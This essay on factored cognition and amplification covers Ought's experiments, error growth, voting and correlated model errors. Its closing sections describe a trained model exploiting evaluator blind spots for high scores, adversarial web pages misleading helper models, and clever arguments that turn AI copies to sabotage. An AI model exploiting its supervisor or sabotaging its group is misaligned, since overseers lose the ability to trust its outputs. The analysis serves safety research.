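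Ought describes the general pattern in terms of probabilities. The claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the quote, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who sees only the quote is therefore right to answer "60%". To move a judge from 60% to 10%, the rest of the review has to contain evidence against the claim with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to one. In some reviews, a quote of 300 characters could have included enough of this evidence, but the limit was 200. In others, the evidence was spread thinly over about 5,000 characters, so no short quote could include enough of it.

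The same problem affected true claims. One film review has a paragraph about a woman named Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works and then has a stranger in a bar spoil the book she is reading. No single sentence praises the film, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Judges rejected twelve true claims, and for six of them part of the reason was that the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree.

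In these trees, the experts who argued for false claims could pick misleading quotes on purpose, which nobody in a cooperative amplified system would do. But every tree also had a second expert whose job was to object, which a cooperative tree doesn't have. The experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for, and some judges saw more than one step of the same tree. Ought proposed letting critics object in their own words and cutting the steps into smaller pieces, but had not yet tried either. Smaller steps would be easier to judge, but they would also divide each review among more people, so they might not help when the missing evidence is scattered throughout the review.

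### Forty-one programmers and one line of code

In an earlier experiment in autumn 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. The first player worked on a problem for ten minutes, making notes in a shared document and writing code. Then a new player, who had seen none of this, took over the notes and code for another ten minutes. The relay continued until somebody had the right answer, which the website can confirm. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four.

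The longest chain had 41 players. Their task was to count the numbers below a certain size in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The program recorded which digits had appeared so far in each number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing, so the program treated 9876543210 as having no 9. The bug was still there when the last player finished.

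A player can read one line of code in a few seconds, but to know whether it is wrong, they have to understand what the record is for. By then there was too much code for most players to get that far in ten minutes. One player remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Turns went better when the previous player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which anybody can do without understanding the larger problem. Tracking down a bug usually requires that understanding. These players could also check their answers on a website, but people who use a tree for an open question won't have such a check.

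People with ten minutes each missed the bug, but a programmer with a free afternoon would probably have found it. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem in the set, but it did not run a rigorous comparison, so the relay doesn't show how much was lost by dividing the work. Play totaled 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and many problems may have run out of players. Most of the volunteers also had little practice at working this way.

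A relay is also a chain rather than a tree. Relay players could read everything earlier players had written if they had time, whereas workers in a tree never see most of the other nodes, however much time they have. But workers in a tree do get a question that someone has narrowed to a size they can handle, which relay players often lacked.

### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and the brain, gives a reason to expect faults between nodes wherever a task needs real expertise. Programmers call a simplification a *leaky abstraction* if the details it is supposed to hide sometimes matter. Byrnes's example is the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule isn't quite true, but experienced programmers can rely on it because they also know its exceptions, which involve things like file paths and calls to system libraries. They remember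 an exception when they see a line of code it applies to, without going through a list.

Dividing a job between two workers can hide a fault from both. For example, one worker is asked whether a Python program written on a Mac will run on Windows, and says yes without seeing the program. The other, who has never used Windows, writes a line that opens /Users/ana/sales.csv, which works on Ana's Mac. The program fails on Windows, although someone who knew Windows and had seen that line would have noticed the problem at once. Byrnes compares factored cognition to a meeting at which you present your report and then leave. If a colleague later suggests something that you tried last week without success, you are not there to object.

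Byrnes describes the same process at more length in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), though a note from 2023 warns readers not to assume that he still agrees with most of it. A physicist who reads about an unfamiliar concept, such as quantum capacitance, tries to fit it in with everything else they believe about physics. Most misunderstandings of the concept contradict something the physicist already knows, so few survive. An expert makes thousands of such comparisons without deciding to, but in a tree, a comparison happens only if some worker thinks to ask for it.

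*Intuition* quotes a related objection about intuition from an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Mathematical geniuses such as Ramanujan could answer very hard problems at once, apparently without going through steps that a tree could copy. If that is the difficulty, a tree will fail to find the answer. Byrnes's argument is more worrying for anyone who has to check a tree, because it predicts wrong answers in which every piece looks sound.

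People who are hopeful about factored cognition can answer that a large tree could assign some workers to check each step against every known exception. With 1,000 steps and 10,000 exceptions, that is ten million small questions, which is too many for volunteers but not for copies of a model. These checks would catch the fault with the file path but would miss any exception not on the list, and the list of ways to misread "the iceberg" has no obvious end. Byrnes was only "cautiously pessimistic" and agreed with someone who replied that a problem of this kind might still have a solution.

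The same people can also argue that small trees of untrained people tell us little about large trees whose workers follow a well-practised method. Even supporters didn't expect a small group to solve the hardest exercises in an unfamiliar textbook without extra help, such as software that suggests how to split a question or stores strategies that worked before. Ought's experience partly supports this. It had hoped participants would discover good ways of asking questions just by trying to win, but concluded that they didn't. Many of their strategies suited only the game's rules or the album reviews, and Ought decided that a few people would have to work on the problem intensively.

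But Ought's own staff also found it hard to come up with good strategies, which is a bad sign for anyone counting on a practised method. Discounting every small tree would make the factored cognition hypothesis almost impossible to test with people, because nobody can run a very large tree with them. Experimenters can at least measure whether trees improve as they get deeper. Ought hoped to show that they do, and thought that a tree with five levels should be reliable for a wider range of claims than a tree with two. It compared only film-review trees with one level of evidence and trees with two. At their best settings, these reached accuracies of 0.65 and 0.69, a gap too small to show that the second level helped.

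## How errors grow across a tree and what voting repairs

Each extra level of a tree adds steps that can go wrong, although Ought hoped that deeper trees would be more reliable. The risk is easiest to calculate for a conjunctive tree, where every node has to be right. If each worker gets a fraction e of questions wrong, independently of the others, all n nodes are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

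If workers are right 999 times out of 1,000, then e = 0.1%. A binary tree with ten rounds of splitting has 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes in all. Even with workers this accurate, the tree gets the right answer only about 13% of the time (0.999²⁰⁴⁷), because it contains about two mistakes on average.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the same formula to find the longest task a language model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps succeeds with probability s. A model that is 99.9% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps, and one that is 99.99% accurate has an even chance of completing 6,931. The paper presents this as good news, since a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. A tree benefits less because each level doubles the number of nodes, so workers who make a tenth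 as many mistakes can support only about three more levels.

Checking can reduce error even though it adds steps. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, raises a paradox about the usual view of fallible reasoning: if every added step adds error, checking a proof should make it less trustworthy. But the formula for error growth covers only steps that must all be right. If a worker errs on 0.1% of questions and a checker catches nine of every ten errors, a wrong answer gets through only when both fail, on 0.01% of questions. Checking helps as long as the checker rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one.

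### Nodes that absorb errors

Few real trees are fully conjunctive. In the holiday tree, suppose a helper reports that the trip to Bali costs 2,400 dollars when it costs 2,300. The traveller has 2,500 dollars, so the worker above still concludes that both trips fit the budget, and the error goes no further. The size of a mistake matters too. The traveller leaves in four weeks, so a helper who says that a new passport takes three weeks instead of two does no harm, but one who says six weeks wrongly rules out Bali.

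Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, compared two extreme cases using logic gates, computer components that turn several yes-or-no inputs into one output. A three-input parity gate outputs yes if an odd number of its inputs are yes, so a single wrong input always makes the output wrong. A three-input majority gate outputs whatever at least two of its inputs agree on, so its output is still correct if one input is wrong and the other two agree. If each input is wrong with a small probability x, the parity gate's output is wrong with probability about 3x, and the majority gate's with probability about 3x².

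Over several levels this makes a very large difference. In the table below, each leaf and each gate goes wrong 0.1% of the time, and every majority gate has three inputs that would all agree without errors.

| Levels above the leaves | Leaves | Final answer wrong, parity gates | Final answer wrong, majority gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 81 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 729 | 44% | 0.1% |
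| 7 | 2,187 | 50% | 0.1% |

At 50%, the parity tree is no better than a coin toss. The majority tree is almost exactly as reliable as the gate at its top, no matter how many levels are below it. People can't choose a majority tree just because it is safer, because whether a node passes errors on depends on its question. A question such as "Do all of these parts work?" needs every answer to be right.

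### Asking every question three times

Redundancy can protect a node even when its question doesn't absorb errors. Three workers answer the question separately, and the node passes up the tree the answer that at least two of them give. In the worst case, wrong workers always give the same wrong answer. The node then fails if at least two workers are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 3e² when e is small.

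With e = 0.1%, that is three failures in a million. The 2,047-node tree now fails about 0.6% of the time, compared with 87% before, for three times the work. Bigger trees, such as the one in this table with about a million leaves, need more than three attempts, but only a few more.

| Attempts at each node | Chance that a node is wrong | 2,047 nodes: final answer right | 2,097,151 nodes: final answer right |
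|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 13% | practically never |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.998% | 98% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | practically always | 99.99% |

Each extra pair of attempts cuts a node's error rate by a factor of about 300, so the number of attempts needed per node grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. If mistakes were independent, controlling error growth would take only a modest amount of extra computation, even for very large trees.

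### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got a language model through more than a million steps this way. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

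The system, called MAKER, gives each move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The call receives the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the new position, which go to the next call. MAKER repeats the call for each move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong attempts give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

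With an error rate of 0.1% and a required lead of three votes (k = 3), voting gets about one step in a billion wrong. Most steps need only three attempts, because voting stops when the first three agree. By this formula, a lead of two votes would give only a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, while a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run made no errors.

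They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the steps where voting can fail.

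Dividing the task into small pieces made voting practical. A single call that had to make all 10,000 moves, with the same 0.1% error rate per move, would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts. Because most attempts would contain a mistake somewhere, few would match. This advantage of dividing up a task gives some support to the factored cognition hypothesis.

But the designers had supplied a sound decomposition. Every call received the same procedure: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The procedure works for any even number of disks. With 21 disks, it moves the whole stack to the wrong peg, even though each of the more than two million moves is legal and follows the procedure. With voting, the calls would follow it just as reliably. In this puzzle, at least, anyone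 can see at the end that the stack is on the wrong peg.

Meyerson and colleagues set out to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. In a smaller experiment, they also let GPT-4.1 mini choose how to split the problem. Some calls proposed splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems, with a rule for combining the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This shows that voting can help choose a decomposition as well as carry one out. However, long multiplication is a familiar method, so the voters had a good split to recognise. The result is weaker evidence about problems for which nobody knows a good split.

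MAKER's error rate per step also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. When one worker carries out many steps in a row, the rate may not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words paired with numbers, then one word per turn. The models had to look up each word's number and keep a running total. Nearly all of them got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model answering without reasoning first was wrong more than half the time.

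To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversations so that a chosen share of a model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when their earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse when some were wrong. Models trained to reason before answering didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped.

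So (1 − e)ⁿ can overestimate the chance that one worker gets a long chain of steps right, because e rises as mistakes build up. A tree avoids much of this by starting each worker afresh. Its workers still read answers from lower in the tree, some of them wrong, and the experiment left open whether another worker's mistakes have the same effect as a model's own. The models without this weakness are more relevant today, since the leading models now reason before they answer.

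### When the vote itself can go wrong

An ordinary program can count MAKER's votes because two correct answers to the same step are identical. If three workers each write a paragraph on whether a city can afford a transit system, somebody has to decide which paragraphs agree, and that judgement can also be wrong. John von Neumann studied the equivalent problem in 1952 for computers with unreliable parts. He alternated layers of gates that compute with layers of majority gates that correct errors, and assumed that every gate, including the majority gates, sometimes gives the wrong output.

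Let v be the probability that a majority gate outputs the opposite of the true majority. If each of its three inputs is wrong with probability a, its output is wrong with probability v + (1 − 2v)(3a² − 2a³). When inputs are wrong 20% of the time, a gate with v = 5% lowers the error rate to 14%, but one with v = 20% raises it to 26%.

The break-even point is v = 1/6. If inputs are wrong 49% of the time, one percentage point better than a coin toss, a perfect three-way vote lowers the error rate to 48.5%, so the advantage grows by half, from 1 point to 1.5. Noise in the gate multiplies any advantage by 1 − 2v. When v is 1/6, that factor is two thirds, which exactly cancels the gain. More accurate inputs gain proportionally less from a vote, so the same noise leaves them worse off. When v is above 1/6, each added round of voting moves every answer closer to a coin toss.

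Von Neumann showed that his method worked with three-input majority gates if v was below 0.73%, and saw that it must fail from 1/6 upwards. That left room for some cleverer arrangement of three-input gates. Hajek and Weller ruled it out in 1991 for circuits in the shape of a tree, where each output feeds only one other gate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for gates with any odd number of inputs k:

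v < 1/2 − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C)

Here C is the number of ways to choose half of k − 1 things. The limit is 1/6, or 16.7%, for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven, and slowly approaches 50% as k grows. No circuit can be more reliable than the gate at its top, and "reliable" in these results means only that the output keeps some fixed advantage over a coin toss, however complex the computation is.

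Correction also takes extra levels. Pippenger proved that tree-shaped circuits that tolerate noise must be deeper than those that don't. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains a sharper bound by Evans and Schulman. A gate with error probability v passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2v)² of the information it receives about any one input. For two-input gates and very large problems, this means the circuit needs at least 6% more levels if v is 1%, and at least 2.8 times as many if v is 10%. If v is above about 14.6%, no number of levels is enough.

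These limits are not very demanding, because most people or models could misjudge fewer than one vote in six on questions they understand. The more important assumption is that gates fail at random, whatever the input, and independently of one another.

### Reliability amplification

In October 2016 Christiano considered how a system of AI workers might correct its own failures. Suppose a person relies on ten assistants, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and any one of them can spoil the result. The combined system fails almost 10% of the time. It is more capable than one assistant but much less reliable, and further rounds of amplification could make failure nearly certain. Christiano called the task of reducing this risk *reliability amplification*, and proposed doing it by deliberation:

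1. Draw three independent copies of the worker.
2. Let them discuss the question, after which each proposes an answer.
3. Each copy votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of the three copies goes wrong 1% of the time, two or more go wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. The important case is a single bad copy, which happens about 2.9% of the time. Picking a proposal at random would select the bad one in a third of those cases, for a total failure rate of about 1%, the same as without the procedure. Any improvement has to come from the good copies recognising each other's proposals. If they can cut the bad proposal's chance of winning from one in three to one in ten, the total failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

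Voting is harder when a question has many good answers, because good copies that choose different ones don't automatically outvote a bad copy. In Christiano's example, a worker picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, no procedure can bring the error below 1%.

Another difficulty arises when an answer is only the first part of a plan. Three workers might propose three different ways to split a question, each with its own way of recombining the results. If the vote picks one split and the worker who proposed it later fails, the other two may not know how to finish. Christiano's solution is for the workers to build a shared plan that any of them can continue. But this requires each worker to write down everything it has in mind, which people often fail to do when they pass work on in short messages.

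Deliberation also takes time that the workers could have spent on the question. And it assumes that the copies are about equally able, because Christiano was concerned with copies that might actively work against their user as well as ones that make honest mistakes. A bad copy much cleverer than the good ones could win them over or influence which of their proposals wins, a danger that ordinary workers' slips don't pose.

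The scheme therefore trades some capability for reliability, while ordinary amplification does the reverse. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would improve both overall. This requires amplification to add more capability for each tenfold loss of reliability than the scheme loses in reversing it. He thought this was plausible but far from certain, and that cascading failures might otherwise be fatal to the whole approach.

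A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it seems to need a small chance of failure on every question. On questions where the worker usually fails, the procedure makes failure more likely. For example, in a three-way vote where wrong workers all give the same answer, the majority is wrong 65% of the time if each worker is wrong 60% of the time, and 97% of the time if each is wrong 90% of the time. Christiano treated failures on particular questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. Another reader asked whether the method relies on independent results, since combining three identical agents would not help, and Christiano agreed that it does.

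### Copies that fail together

Two workers can have the same average error rate of 0.1% but err in different ways. The first errs at random, on any question, once in every 1,000 attempts. The second always gives the same wrong answer to one question in 1,000 and never errs on the rest. A test that tries each of many questions once can't distinguish them, and a 2,047-node tree of either worker has a 13% chance of being right. Three votes per node raise that chance to 99.4% for the first worker's tree, but the second's stays at 13% even with a thousand votes per node.

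Workers can also make both kinds of mistake. In the next table, the total error rate stays at 0.1%, but the share of errors common to all copies varies.

| Share of errors common to all copies | One attempt | Three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 99.4% | 100% |
| One tenth | 13% | 81% | 81% |
| Half | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| All | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Three votes remove nearly all the random errors, and further votes add almost nothing. Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared across votes, affecting one question in 10,000, the tree fails nearly a fifth of the time.

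A mild case occurred in MAKER at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In several attempts, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and illegally moved disk 13 onto it. Two sample answers contained this same error but put disk 13 at opposite ends of the list in the new position. Because votes had to match exactly, these counted as rival answers, and the right answer didn't have to beat their combined total. Further samples after the vote confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing. Meyerson and colleagues found no obvious reason why this step was so much harder than others like it.

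They suggest rewording the question between attempts, or using different models, so that mistakes overlap less. Rewording might well have helped at step 10,241, where the model often read the list correctly. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three sets of tasks, the largest covering 349 models, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, so they may not make better voters. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both failed, a rate so high that it may reflect some undisclosed connection between them.

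More recent results agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Some of these right answers were probably lucky guesses, and weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, so the gap overstates what a better way of combining answers could recover.

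*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this overlap comes from events that surprise everyone, but those events affect human forecasters too. These comparisons were all between different models, whereas an amplified system sends its subquestions to copies of one model. Because the copies share all their training, there is even less reason to expect their misconceptions to differ.

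None of this gives the share of errors common to all copies on the questions in a particular tree, which a designer would need to know. That share may be tiny for simple, repetitive steps. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen Hanoi steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. The share appears to be large for law and forecasting, which are more like the questions for which people most want a tree.

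Repeating a question across copies can reveal random errors, because copies that err at different times give different answers. When the copies all lack the same knowledge, they agree, and their agreement looks the same as if they knew the answer. An obfuscated decomposition depends on errors from this shared ignorance.

If three helpers had searched each of the million ranges for a factor of RSA-2048, all of them would have answered "no", including the three whose range contained the factor. With a hundred helpers per range, the top worker would have received a hundred million "no" answers and still believed that the number was prime.

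## How bad decompositions arise without a deceiver

In the search for a factor of RSA-2048, every helper was honest, but the worker at the top still came to believe something false. How often this happens depends on how much pressure there is for a tree's faults to look sound. Accidental faults are honest mistakes and are under no such pressure. Selected faults are under some, because workers keep the splits and messages that convince them and drop the rest. The pressure is strongest on adversarial faults, where an attacker slips a harmful message into the tree or controls one of its nodes, because the attacker can design the fault to pass inspection.

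### Honest mistakes

Suppose a worker has to find out whether anyone has broken into an office network, and asks one helper about the servers and another about the routers. Both correctly report no sign of an intruder, so the worker answers "no". The answer is wrong because the intruder is in a printer. The worker had ten minutes for the job and forgot that printers are on the network too.

Whether anyone notices the fault is partly luck. A colleague who had recently set up a printer would object to the split at once, while another might read it repeatedly without seeing anything wrong. Accidental faults range from obvious to invisible, so inspection catches a good share of them.

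Workers can also all make the same honest mistake. A commenter on Christiano's proposals gave the example of an amplified system that translates a text using its workers' knowledge of linguistics. If linguists are wrong about some concept, everyone who has studied the subject has learned the same error, and there may be no approach that avoids the concept.

### Errors that survive inspection

Inspection removes the mistakes that look wrong, which leaves the ones that look right. The selection argument starts from this observation:

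1. A tree produces many candidates. Workers think of different ways to split a question, and their helpers send up many different messages.
2. A worker keeps the candidates that seem convincing and discards the others.
3. A convincing candidate can be wrong.
4. So the errors that reach the top of the tree are those that convinced every worker on the way.

Someone who trusts large trees can hardly reject the first premise, because a tree is supposed to try many approaches until it finds a clever split, such as Euclid's, that no worker would think of straight away. The second is also hard to avoid, because a worker with several candidates has to choose somehow. The third holds because workers with a few minutes each can check only whether a split is plausible.

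The conclusion concerns the kind of error that survives, while the number of surviving errors depends on how rare good candidates are. Suppose workers consider 1,000 ways of splitting a hard question, of which 10 are good. They accept every good split and reject 99% of the 990 bad ones. About 10 bad splits then pass along with the 10 good ones, so about half of the accepted splits are bad.

| Good splits among 1,000 | Share of bad splits that pass | Share of accepted splits that are bad |
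|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 91% |

Inspection still raised the share of good splits from 1% to 50%. On an easy question, where half of all splits would work, almost all the splits that pass the same inspection are good. Selection therefore causes trouble mainly on hard questions, which are the ones people would most want to give to a tree.

If a second inspector's errors were independent of the first's, about 99% of the splits remaining after the second inspection would be good. A copy of the first inspector would have the same blind spots and pass all ten bad splits again.

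### Looking for too long

A worker who needs only one split will probably take the most convincing candidate, so the number of candidates the worker looks at also matters. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being good and a 0.1% chance of being misleading, meaning bad but more convincing than any good one. The rest are bad and look worse than the good ones. After n candidates, the most convincing is good with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ. The first term is the probability that none is misleading, and the second subtracts the probability that none is either misleading or good.

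| Candidates considered | Chance that the most convincing one is good |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 240 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero |

Searching more helps up to about 240 candidates, because the worker is more likely to find a good split. Beyond that, the worker has probably found one already, and further searching mostly raises the chance of finding a misleading split that seems better. A worker who considers 10,000 candidates almost always chooses a bad split, and finds it more convincing than any of the hundred or so good ones also found.

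These figures are only an illustration. If workers always found good splits more convincing than bad ones, searching longer could only help. That assumption may be nearly true in mathematics, since a worker can check a short proof completely. It's less plausible for economic policy, where a neat split can be more appealing than an accurate one.

### A message that everyone passes on

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea of selection to HCH in a 2022 post that he described as a rant, meant to convey his intuitions more than his considered view. HCH looked to him like an infinite bureaucracy, and he wrote that selection operates whatever the bureaucrats intend. Supporters of HCH reply that its workers, unlike real bureaucrats, are all trying to help, but Wentworth wrote that most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help.

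When a reader asked for an example, Wentworth imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and argues for it. If people find the argument gripping, they pass it on, whether or not it is correct. Workers higher up receive other messages of the same sort and have to choose which to send further. In an exponentially large tree, the message that reaches the top may have been selected for its persuasiveness from an enormous number of others.

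A small difference in persuasiveness is enough to determine which stray messages reach the top of the tree. Suppose a tree has 20 levels above its leaves, and 1% of the stray messages sent from the leaves are gripping. At each level, workers pass on a gripping message 90% of the time and an ordinary stray message 50% of the time. A gripping message then has a 12% chance of reaching the top, compared with about one in a million for an ordinary one. If we ignore the contests between messages, more than 99.9% of the stray messages that reach the top are gripping.

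Wentworth also expected workers to leave out evidence against their own answers, as people tend to do by reflex. An answer presented without objections is more convincing, so it spreads further. If workers could run experiments, they would tend to avoid those likely to prove them wrong. When an answer failed, they would look for the fault in someone else's branch, and those who successfully shifted the blame would be believed more often.

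Christiano had already named selection among messages as one of two ways a group could misbehave even though each member behaved well. He thought the problem could probably be solved by making groups, as well as individuals, more reliable and harder to attack. But he found it complicated and confusing, and said we lacked the tools to analyse it.

### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, doubted that experience with human institutions carries over to HCH. Real people have different interests, even if most of them consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so organisations have to limit the number of coordinators, while a tree can include any number of them. Dai pointed to economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient, which assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of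 the inefficiency in these theories disappears.

Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still lack information. They don't know which piece of work led to the result, or how much a request will burden somebody else. In a market, prices convey some of this, and would be useful even if everyone wanted the same thing. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

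Another commenter supported this with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates often spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked, but would pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took. Everyone already trusted the others to report their risks honestly, but the payments still greatly reduced the negotiating.

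Dai accepted that finding out other people's costs is hard work, but replied that a theoretical tree has unlimited free labour for it. Rival interests cause a different problem, because they lead people to distort the information. Dai asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still not be enough, and thought Wentworth had been too confident without answering this. Like Wentworth, Dai was sceptical of HCH, but partly for other reasons.

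Wentworth argued that if adding more coordinators kept helping, organisations would spend a much larger part of their budgets on them. But he noted that this argument could be wrong, because managers may hire too few coordinators to avoid competing with them for influence.

Shah was more hopeful about trees than Wentworth was. If one AI model does all the work, its designers can develop an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a large organisation would have to pay to train each employee in it. Identical workers should also have less office politics. With two subquestions per worker, 100 rounds of the training loop approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation is large enough to try.

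Wentworth accepted the argument about protocols, but said that if so much depended on them, they should be central to the proposals and people should already be testing them. He found the argument about size less convincing, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and because one could defend any scheme by saying that it might work completely differently at a much larger scale.

Both sides cited Ought's relay of programmers, in which most problems went unsolved. Wentworth thought the relay confirmed what anyone who had worked at a company would expect. Shah had also predicted trouble before anyone played. He estimated that one problem might need more than 1,500 ten-minute turns, and thought a player might solve an easier one by ignoring the notes and working it out alone. A participant later told Wentworth that players had solved problems in much this way. Since Shah expected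 the poor result and was still hopeful, the relay doesn't settle their disagreement. Shah also thought the players could have done much better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

Their remaining disagreement was largely a difference in what each could imagine. Shah pictured a team of copies of himself doing far better than he could alone, given time to get used to a protocol. Wentworth thought copies of himself would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies. He also believed they would watch for persuasive nonsense, but he distrusted this belief. He wrote that most people probably think a bureaucracy of themselves would work better than existing ones, and that most of them are probably wrong.

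None of this evidence measures how messages spread through a tree. Wentworth's examples show that well-meaning people coordinate badly, but the cause could be a lack of information and time rather than bad ideas outcompeting good ones. Dai's economic theories concern people with rival interests, so they can't show that people without rival interests would do well. Shah acknowledged that selection could become a major problem, but knew of no good real-world evidence that it is severe enough to make teams not worth having.

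The selection argument works without rival interests, as long as workers sometimes find a wrong message more convincing than a right one, so Dai's objection weakens Wentworth's evidence more than his mechanism. A protocol could change how messages spread, though, for example by telling every worker to drop any reply that doesn't answer the question. If this reduced the chance of passing on a gripping stray message from 90% to 50% at each level, only about one in a million would reach the top.

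Such a rule will sometimes block information that the person at the top urgently needs but nobody asked for. It also can't stop a wrong answer that is relevant, polite and plausible, since a rule that rejected every answer of that kind would reject right ones too. Workers need some contact with the facts to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. One commenter suggested that HCH was especially vulnerable to selection because its workers so rarely test anything, and asked whether people in a laboratory would do better. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about a group of copies that could run experiments.

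### When training does the searching

Selection can also happen during distillation, depending on how the new model learns. In the loop described earlier, the model imitates the amplified system's answers. In another version, a form of reinforcement learning, the model proposes its own answers, the amplified system scores them, and training adjusts the model to earn higher scores. Ought's factored evaluation would fit this version.

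Training then becomes a very long search for answers that score well. If the evaluators have a blind spot and the model happens to give an answer that exploits it, the high score makes similar answers more likely in future. A commenter who raised this worry pointed out that the model might trigger a flaw in the evaluation while working on something unrelated, without trying to fool anyone, in which case inspecting it for hostile plans would find none.

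*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* similarly argues that when one AI system supervises another, the "adversary" may just be stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that improves a model in many small steps. When the model learns from the supervisor's feedback, exploiting the supervisor's weaknesses becomes part of the training objective.

A researcher replied to the commenter that he was less worried, because training changes a model gradually. An amplified version of an earlier model could inspect the later ones, find the last sound one and restart training from there. He also expected training to be much less sophisticated than the model, so the most dangerous attacks would come from the model itself. The commenter answered that a crude search with enough computing power might eventually find every flaw, and that future training methods might not be gradual.

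Imitation avoids this search during distillation, but Christiano didn't think it avoided the underlying problem. People inside an amplified system also search for good answers, and amplification multiplies their searching, so evaluators with blind spots are a danger there too.

### Attacks and small pieces

An adversarial fault starts with someone who wants the tree to fail, but that person need not be a worker. A helper who looks up February weather in Bali might read a web page written to mislead systems like this one. Suppose a bad message passes inspection 1% of the time by chance. An attacker who can test messages on a copy of the worker needs about 100 attempts to find one that passes, and can then send only that one, which will probably work on all the other copies too.

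Christiano defined an attack as a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Reliability amplification lets the other copies outvote one that goes wrong by chance, but when ten copies read the same clever argument, all ten may turn to sabotage. *Security amplification* is his term for making a group harder to attack than its members. He measured security by how hard it is to find a harmful input, since one that is exponentially hard to find will never come up in practice.

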